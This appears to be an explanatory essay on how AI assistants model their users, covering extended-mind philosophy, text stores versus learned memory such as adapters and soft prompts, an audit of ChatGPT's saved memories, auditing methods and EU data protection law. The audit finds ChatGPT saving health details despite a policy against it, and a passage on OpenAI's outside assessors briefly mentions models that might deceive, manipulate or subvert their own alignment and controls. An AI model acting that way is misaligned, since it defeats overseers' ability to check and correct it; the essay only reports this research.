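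The tests of individuality and updating exclude most web pages that an assistant can search, such as a stranger's post about their diet, because the assistant doesn't keep those pages as records about a user and revise them as the user changes. Web search therefore mostly doesn't raise the same problem, and excluding these pages doesn't depend on what is inside the network.

#### Differences that experiments can find

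Rupert supports his view with two effects from memory research. In one experiment, people memorise pairs of names, such as husbands and wives. The experimenter then says that the couples have all divorced and remarried, and people learn the new pairs more slowly because the old ones interfere. Someone who wrote both lists in a notebook would not have this problem.

The other effect is that people remember a pair of words such as "cow" and "ball" better if they make up their own sentence connecting them. A notebook would give the right answer no matter who had written the sentence. Rupert concludes that internal memory and external notes are different kinds of thing, even if both store information.

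The contrast is less clear in assistants, because interference does occur in their text stores. For example, Mem0 retrieved expired interests that misled GPT-5.5.

Rupert also observes that a person who kept track of a conversation by writing it down and flipping through the pages could hardly converse. A chatbot does something close to this, since the network processes the whole conversation again for each reply. Text outside the network therefore serves some of the functions that short-term memory serves in people.

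#### Whether the two views predict anything different

A swap test can't choose between Rupert's view and Clark's, because both predict that the replies will follow the exchanged records.

Murphy's *Pluralist Explanationism and the Extended Mind* reports a similar criticism by the philosopher Mark Sprevak. Supporters of extended cognition and their opponents, who favor the embedded theory, each claim that their own theory gives better explanations, but Sprevak argues that this can't decide between the two theories.

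In *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?*, Baumgartner and Wilutzky discuss an experiment in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. The participants kept looking back at the pattern instead of memorising it, and did worse when they had to hold their gaze still. Some philosophers inferred that the eye movements were part of the thinking, because the task and the eye movements affected each other.

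Baumgartner and Wilutzky object that nobody can change a whole process without also changing some of its parts. An experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of the whole on a part in the way this inference requires. They conclude that experiments can show that something is *not* part of a cognitive process but never that it is, so researchers have to draw the boundary using considerations such as simplicity and explanatory power.

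If they are right, experiments on assistants could rule out a store that never affected replies as part of the user model, but they couldn't establish that an influential store was part of it. Defenders of the internal-only view would then have to show that their boundary is more useful or more principled than the alternatives. Designs that store information about users as learned numbers are a good test of whether it is.

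### "Vegetarian since March" in three forms

Suppose a user has mentioned in several chats that they became vegetarian in March. An ordinary memory store might contain the words "vegetarian since March". Once retrieval adds these words to the context, the network converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers.

A per-user adapter has no such line. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves each of the network's large weight matrices $W$ as it was and adds the product of two much smaller ones, $B_u$ and $A_u$, which belong to user $u$:

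$$W_u = W + B_u A_u$$

The developer trains $B_u$ and $A_u$ on the user's chats until the network predicts those chats better. If she often mentions lentils and asks about protein, the network with her adapter should become more likely to suggest lentils. No single number in the adapter represents that she is vegetarian.

A soft prompt is instead added to the model's input. It consists of vectors like those for ordinary tokens, but they are learned directly during training, so they needn't correspond to any words. In the simplest version, each user has one fixed set of vectors, which the software puts before every question that user asks.

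Latent Personal Memory, the system that Das and colleagues built, makes the soft prompt depend on the question. Each user has about 65,000 learned numbers, arranged in eight blocks of "slots". When she asks for dinner ideas, a small network shared by all users compares her question with the slots and combines the best matches in each block into one vector. The language model then receives the eight vectors followed by the question:

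$$\text{reply} \sim f_\theta\big(P_1(x, M_{u,1}) \oplus \cdots \oplus P_8(x, M_{u,8}) \oplus x\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $M_{u,h}$ is block $h$ of the user's slots, and $P_h$ is the step that turns the block into a vector. The language model's weights $\theta$ don't change. To train the slots, the software goes through the user's history in chunks. It uses one chunk to select from the slots, then adjusts the slots so that the language model predicts the next chunk better. It loads her slots at the start and saves them at the end.

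The formula has the same structure as the one for a text store. In both, a query selects from stored information about one user, and an unchanged network takes the result and the question as input.

User embeddings are a related method. *USER-LLM* (Liu and Ning, 2024) describes a Google system in which a separate network learns to predict a user's next action from past ones, such as restaurant visits and the ratings that followed, and produces vectors that summarise the user. The language model can receive these vectors as a soft prompt or access them in its middle layers through cross-attention, which lets it use the vectors most relevant to the text it is processing. In a test of predicting which film a user would watch next, this approach did better than giving the language model the history as text, and its advantage grew with longer histories.

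#### What each form preserves

Das and colleagues compared these methods on 589 multiple-choice questions about 20 simulated users, with Qwen3-8B as the language model.

| How the assistant held the history | Recalling facts | Tracking preference changes | Recalling reasons for changes | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text in the context | 46.6% | 73.4% | 81.8% | 53.3% |
| Retrieved passages of text | 52.7% | 54.0% | 64.9% | 44.5% |
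| Text records made by LightMem | 44.5% | 35.3% | 54.5% | 41.8% |
| Per-user adapter | 33.6% | 61.2% | 74.7% | 44.3% |
| Fixed soft prompt | 33.6% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 31.2% |
| Embeddings turned into a soft prompt | 28.1% | 59.7% | 70.7% | 40.8% |
| Latent Personal Memory | 35.6% | 66.9% | 80.8% | 48.2% |

Every method that used text recalled facts better than every method that used learned numbers. Rupert looked for this kind of difference between notes and internal memory. But the other measures don't divide this way. On tracking preference changes, the adapter was within about 7 points of retrieved text and 30 points ahead of the fixed soft prompt. Clark similarly suspected that people's outside processes differ from their inner ones no more than the inner ones differ from each other.

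The learned methods did especially poorly on dates. On questions about time in LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations between two people, Latent Personal Memory scored 10.9% and the adapter 7.7%, compared with 23.1% for retrieved text and 36.1% for the full text. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their system is weak on exact facts and suggest pairing it with an explicit store of them. An assistant with only the learned slots might therefore suggest meatless dinners but be unable to say that the user gave up meat in March.

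The forms would also have to be updated differently if she started eating fish in September. Anyone could change the line of text to "pescatarian since September". With slots or an adapter, the developer would have to train the numbers further on her new chats, which might alter other information they encoded about her.

| | Text record | Latent Personal Memory | Per-user adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
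| Persistence | Lasts until someone deletes it, and a new language model can read it | Lasts as a file, but was trained to work with one language model | Lasts as a file, but fits only the language model it was trained for |
| Ease of revision | Easy: change one line | Hard: needs more training | Hard: needs more training |
| Readability | Anyone can read it | No one can read the diet from the numbers directly | No one can read the diet from the numbers directly |
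| Location | Outside the weights; enters as words | Outside the weights; enters as vectors alongside the question | In a separate file until loaded; then changes the network's calculations |

Das and colleagues describe their slots as interpretable, but in a weaker sense than readable text is. On a two-dimensional map of the slots, each user's slots formed a separate cluster. Claude Opus 4.7 read the conversations of four users and judged one to be the least similar to the rest, and that user's cluster was also the farthest from the others. These results suggest that the slots reflect differences between users, but they don't show which numbers, if any, represent a vegetarian diet.

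### Memory inside the attention mechanism

Another design brings the store closer to the network's own calculations. In an ordinary language model, each token has query, key and value vectors. Attention compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and draws most on the values whose keys match best.

In *Extended Mind Transformers*, Klett and Ahle (2024) ran long documents through a language model and saved the keys and values it computed. When the model later wrote an answer, each token could retrieve the few saved keys closest to its query and attend to their values along with those from the current context. This system retrieves again for each token, whereas ordinary retrieval chooses text once, before the model starts its answer. The method needed no further training.

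To check that the model was using the saved documents, Klett and Ahle put false facts in the documents, such as the wrong songwriter for "These Boots Were Made For Walking". Their system gave the altered document's answer 6% more often on average than the best methods of the time. It worked well only when most of the network's layers could retrieve from the store. They linked this requirement to Clark and Chalmers's condition that information be constantly available, and named the system after *The Extended Mind*.

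The same method could store a user's chats, though Klett and Ahle tested it only on documents. The keys and values for "vegetarian since March" would be activations that the network computed in March and the software saved in a file. If activations are part of a user model while the network computes them, a supporter of the internal-only view would need a reason to exclude them once they are saved. That reason couldn't be that they are text or came from outside the network.

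### Files of numbers and files of text

Researchers disagree about which of these designs are internal. Das and colleagues call text records external to the language model and say latent methods encode information in its internal representations. Klett and Ahle call their saved keys and values external memories, although the network computed them. Xu and colleagues list embeddings and natural-language prompts as alternative ways to represent the same explicit preferences.

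Location doesn't distinguish the designs while the user is away, because her slots, an adapter and a line of text can all be stored in a file on a server.

Where they enter the network doesn't distinguish slots from text either. The network first converts text into vectors, so both are numbers by the first layer. Strictly, the slots are neither the language model's weights nor its activations, so someone who counts only those two must treat the slots as evidence about the user, like the line of text, even though training produced the slots and nobody can read them.

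The adapter has a better claim to count, because it changes the network's calculations for every request instead of adding to the input. The distinction may not matter much in practice. On a test of school mathematics, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 92.3% to 90.7% with adapters and to 90.8% with Latent Personal Memory.

It is also unclear when the adapter would count as part of the user model. If it counts while stored as a file, that is probably because the software will load it when the user returns, but the software will load her text records then too. If it counts only after loading, the assistant has no model of her between conversations, even though it has weights trained only on her data.

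Underived content is a more principled basis for separating numbers from text. The slots don't get their meaning from any convention, and training shaped them to predict this particular user's words. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, that might give the slots the function of carrying information about her. But much of their case concerns fine-tuning with human feedback, while the slots learn only to predict text, so it's uncertain whether the slots would qualify.

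If the slots count as part of a model of the user, they count while stored on the server as well as while in use. The important distinction would then be between learned and written records, rather than between what is inside and outside the network. A supporter who accepts this would have to say that an assistant can have a model of a user while she is asleep, provided that the company stores what it knows about her as numbers rather than sentences.

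## What an auditor would have to inspect under each answer

Suppose a regulator asks an auditor what an assistant's model of the woman with the gluten allergy contains and whether it is accurate. Depending on which answer is right, the auditor would need her stored records, the network's activations or a working copy of the assistant.

### Checking the records and their sources

An audit of the store covers every record under the user's account, including saved facts, the profile, searchable chats, and any files or emails the assistant can use. To judge whether a record is accurate, the auditor also needs to know which message or background process produced it. A line about gluten is probably right if it came from the user's own remark in March, but it may describe her brother if it came from a summary she pasted in by mistake.

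Retrieval logs would show which records the software placed in the context for each reply. If the assistant suggests couscous, the auditor could check the log to see whether the search missed the record of the user's allergy or the language model failed to use it. ChatGPT users can see some of this information in a list called Sources, which may appear below a reply and shows chats, saved memories, files or emails that contributed to it. OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor.

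The company that runs the assistant could do all of this today. Independent researchers mostly have to rely on the data users can obtain about themselves.

### An audit of 2,050 ChatGPT memories

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, audited real memory stores in this way. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The researchers studied exports donated by 80 ChatGPT users, most of them in Europe or the United States, who had requested their data under this right. Each user had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use.

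ChatGPT saved memories with an internal tool called "bio". Dash and colleagues searched the exports for successful uses of this tool, then traced each to the user's preceding message. They found 2,050 memory entries from 1,058 conversations, belonging to 65 of the 80 people.

They first checked who had started each entry. Only 84 of the triggering messages (4%) contained a phrase such as "remember" or "add to memory", so they attribute the other 96% to ChatGPT. That share may be somewhat too high, because the phrases they list are all in English and 30 of the 65 people mostly wrote in other languages. A keyword search can also miss requests in any language.

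The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the entries, and it labeled 52% of them as containing psychological information, such as desires, intentions, emotions or beliefs. Desires were by far the most common kind, appearing in 73% of those entries. One entry recorded that a user was afraid of failing, particularly in major career decisions. An entry like this supports more predictions about a person than a name or a job title does.

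GPT-4o also labelled 28% of entries as containing personal data under the GDPR, and 7% as containing data in the GDPR's specially protected categories, such as health. About a third of the participants had health information in their stored memories, although OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive details unless the user asked. These figures are less reliable than those for psychological content. When two of the researchers labelled a sample, their labels matched GPT-4o's 93% of the time for psychological content but only 74% for personal data.

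Finally, Dash and colleagues tested whether the entries were faithful to what users had written. They measured how many of an entry's words appeared in the user's messages and asked GPT-4o to rate how well the messages supported the entry, from 1 (unsupported or contradicted) to 5 (directly stated).

| Text compared with the memory | Average word overlap | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The message that triggered it | 47% | 3.4 |
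| The user's messages in that conversation | 63% | 4.11 |
| Those messages and earlier memories from the conversation | 70% | 4.11 |
| The user's full history, including all earlier memories | 84% | 4.25 |

The researchers summarise the last row by saying that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what the user wrote. Word overlap is weak evidence for this, because "the user has a gluten allergy" shares most of its words with a message about a sister who has one. The full history also includes memories that ChatGPT wrote, so a mistake it saved earlier could appear to support a later entry.

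The ratings are better evidence. Given the full history, GPT-4o rated 77% of the entries as stated by users directly or in other words, 14% as following logically, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The researchers checked 50 of the memories and agreed with GPT-4o's ratings about 94% of the time. Some ratings were too low because ChatGPT had read uploaded files that GPT-4o wasn't given. Other low ratings reflected guesses by ChatGPT, such as saving that a user liked Nirvana when the user had asked for bands like Nirvana.

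Dash and colleagues also had open-weight language models imitate ChatGPT's choice of what to save. Two of the researchers judged the imitations very similar to the real entries in 78% to 84% of cases, depending on the method. The team used the same models in a tool that rewords a message before the user sends it. For example, someone who needs to quit cannabis could ask for quitting strategies without mentioning their own need. In a small test of 36 messages, GPT-4o rated at least 94% of the reworded versions as revealing less about the user.

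The audit has two larger gaps. It covers ChatGPT's saved memories but not the profile that a background process now writes. It also examines only how entries got into the store, so it can't show which ones ChatGPT retrieved or whether they changed its replies.

### Incomplete summaries and incomplete deletion

Auditing the newer profile is harder because ChatGPT's memory summary page is incomplete. OpenAI says the page may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or from a source that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. If the gluten allergy is missing from the page, the auditor can't conclude that ChatGPT has no record of it.

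Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* adds that users can easily find and delete a wrong fact they stated, but a wrong assumption the system made is much harder to notice. An outside auditor could estimate how much the summary omits by mentioning 50 invented facts in a test account, then comparing those that appear in the summary with those that affect replies.

An auditor would have to test deletion separately, because the same information can be in several places. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a remembered detail to delete it from the summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, and files, and to disconnect any app that contains it. A button labelled "Don't mention this again" only reduces future references and leaves the source in place. If a user turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats.

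OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging. An auditor should therefore delete the allergy everywhere, wait more than 30 days, and check again with memory switched on. Only someone with access to OpenAI's servers could confirm that the logs were gone.

### Reading the activations during a conversation

On the internal-only view, the auditor must run a decoder on the activations while the network answers the user's questions, with the user's usual records in the context. This requires access to the weights or to a service that runs the decoder for the auditor.

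The auditor would also need to compare the decoder with a classifier given only the text, as Garg did with earlier probes. That text must include any retrieved records. If the context contains "has a gluten allergy", finding the allergy in the activations reveals little. It would be more informative to find that the network represents the user as living alone when nothing in the text makes this obvious, and that changing that representation changes the portions it suggests.

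Such an audit can miss traits that the decoder reads poorly, and its results apply only to the conversations tested. The network may represent her diet when she asks about dinner but not when she asks about compound interest. Readings from 20 conversations would therefore be repeated measurements of a state that can vary, rather than a copy of a stored record about her.

There is also no lasting record of the activations to give the user, and saving them wouldn't help much. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 activations each per token, so a 1,000-token context produces about 131 million numbers. If the decoder showed that the network had represented her as a man, correcting the activations would fix only one reply. A lasting correction would have to be made in the weights or a memory store.

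Researchers can run this audit on open-weight models, as Choi and colleagues did. For ChatGPT, they would need OpenAI's permission.

### What OpenAI's outside assessors can inspect

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would assess its models from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access can include source code, training data and model checkpoints, depending on what each assessment needs, according to OpenAI's description quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights, so an assessor who could run one with their own software could, in principle, read the model's activations.

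Goodfire comes closest to having the access an auditor would need, because OpenAI says Goodfire will "analyze model internals". But its task is to monitor and debug training runs and work on alignment, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce has the most relevant expertise, since its researchers built the decoder that reads a language model's beliefs about users. Its staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They can use a handful of models, some of their own tools, and the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The pilot's terms don't mention activations or users' memory stores. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

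According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

None of these assignments is an audit of user models. An assessor might get the technical access needed for such an audit, but would also need conversations and stored records from consenting users.

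Critics consider the access too narrow even for its stated purposes. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, but it plans a broader assessment in early 2027 and will publish the requests OpenAI declined.

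### Testing the whole assistant

An auditor who attributes the user model to the whole system has to run the assistant and observe its replies. The most useful setup is a private copy, which only the company can provide, where the auditor can load any memory store, choose the language model and read the retrieval logs. Anyone can run a rougher test with a few test accounts, although the company might change the software or the language model during it.

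The auditor would begin with a swap test, exchanging two users' records to see whether the replies change to match. Invented users are safer than real ones, because swapping real records would reveal one person's private details, such as an allergy, to another. The accounts also need neutral names, because OpenAI says ChatGPT may use the account name, which would not move with the records. ChatGPT may also use remembered details in its web searches, so a record can affect a reply by changing which pages the search finds. Repeating the test with web search off would separate this effect from the record's direct influence.

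Next, the auditor would replace the language model but keep the store, to find out how much of the behaviour depends on how the model interprets the records. Last, the auditor would delete the store and check whether any information about the user remains.

#### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. An auditor asks an assistant to plan a week of dinners, 200 times in each of four conditions, always in a new conversation. The store either contains the line about the gluten allergy or is empty. The user either mentions that she felt ill after eating a baguette or gives no hint. The table shows how often the suggested dinners contain no wheat.

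| | No hint | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| Empty store | 10% | 50% |
| Line about gluten | 80% | 90% |

Without a hint, the stored line raises the share of wheat-free replies by 70 points, from 10% to 80%. With an empty store, the hint raises it by 40 points, from 10% to 50%. That 40-point increase comes from inference within the conversation, because the assistant has no stored information to use.

The two effects overlap. Writing $p_{sh}$ for the share with the stored line present ($s=1$) or absent ($s=0$), and the hint present ($h=1$) or absent ($h=0$), the overlap appears as an interaction:

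$$p_{11} - p_{10} - p_{01} + p_{00} = 90 - 80 - 50 + 10 = -30$$

When the user gives the hint, the stored line adds only 40 points, since the assistant would often have avoided wheat anyway. An auditor who tested only conversations with hints would therefore underestimate the store's effect by 30 points.

The 70 points still include the effect of how the language model interprets the line. To examine that interpretation, the auditor repeatedly asks for a stir-fry recipe and counts how often the assistant warns about wheat in soy sauce.

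| | Empty store | Line about gluten | Effect of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old language model | 5% | 20% | 15 points |
| New language model | 5% | 60% | 55 points |

The line is the same in both rows, so the extra 40 points come from what the new language model does with it. An auditor could not find this difference by reading the database or by testing the two language models without her records.

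After deleting the line and every known source of it, the auditor asks for dinners without a hint another 200 times. This time 14% of the replies contain no wheat, compared with 10% for the account that never had the line. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.14 \times 0.86}{200} + \frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{200}} \approx 0.032$$

or 3.2 points, so chance could easily explain a gap of 4 points. With about 530 replies in each condition, the standard error would fall to 2 points. If the gap were still there, the auditor could look for a record that the assistant had derived from the allergy, such as "prefers dinners with rice", or for an adapter trained on the old chats.

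Behavioural tests cover only the questions the auditor thinks to ask. Suppose the store also contained a false record that the user had a criminal conviction. Thousands of dinner requests would not reveal it, but anyone who read the store would see it.

### What European law requires

A company has the same legal duties whether a stored memory counts as part of a user model or as evidence. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The line about gluten is personal data because it is stored under the woman's account, and it gets stricter protection because it concerns her health.

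By the same definition, nearly all the memories that Dash and colleagues collected were probably personal data, including the one about Nirvana. GPT-4o may have found personal data in only 28% of them because it classified each entry by its text alone, regardless of whose account it was in.

The law can't settle the philosophical question either. Mr Jones's bonus is personal data, although Wahlster denied that the database had a user model.

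The GDPR also regulates profiling, which it defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, interests or behaviour. A background process that writes a profile fits this definition well. An inference that the network makes during a conversation and never records could also fit, because the definition doesn't require the result to be stored. Profiling is legal if the company has a valid legal basis, but stricter rules apply to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, which would include refusing someone a loan but not suggesting a dinner.

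The rights of access and erasure are easiest to apply to a store. She can ask for a copy of her records, have the company correct a line that still lists her address as Seattle, and, on certain grounds, have records erased. A summary page that omits details would not be a complete copy. Once activations no longer exist, there is nothing to copy or erase. But if an auditor saved a decoder's readings under her name, those readings would be new personal data, and she could ask for them too.

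### Whether a trained model contains personal data

Regulators have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority published a discussion paper arguing that a language model stores no personal data. *Do large language models store personal data?* (poklaszlo, 2024) reports the authority's conclusion that merely storing a language model is therefore not processing under the GDPR. Part of the authority's argument is that a language model works with fragments of words, so longer words and whole sentences don't go into it intact (Hamburg DPA, 2024). The authority also held that what remains after training lacks a "direct, targeted association to individuals", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024).

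A system can store a sentence in fragments and still reproduce it. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that most language models memorise at least a small part of their training data, word for word or nearly so, and argues that data protection law may therefore apply to the models themselves.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, had by then rejected a general rule. In EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December, the board concluded that models trained on personal data are not anonymous in every case and that authorities must assess each claim of anonymity separately. Two risks must both be insignificant, taking into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use:

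- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to

To check this, an authority would review the company's documents, including evidence of how well the model resists extraction attempts. Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI, 2025) also disagreed with Hamburg's. In July 2025, it stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim, and opened a consultation on how to deal with this.

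The disagreement hardly affects the memory store. Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation* notes that, even on Hamburg's view, people can ask for information about an AI system's inputs and outputs, and ask to have them corrected or deleted. The EDPB considers that the GDPR applies to personal data that a company collects while operating a model, even if the model itself is anonymous. This includes an allergy that a user mentions in a chat.

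An adapter trained on one user's chats would be a harder case, because it consists of weights. Yet Hamburg's reason for excluding weights wouldn't apply well to it, since the company keeps the adapter for one identified person. The adapter would also probably fail the EDPB's test if a few questions to the adapted model revealed that the user avoids gluten. The company would then have duties towards her for the adapter as well as for the line of text. It could easily delete the adapter, but it would struggle to tell her what the adapter contained about her.
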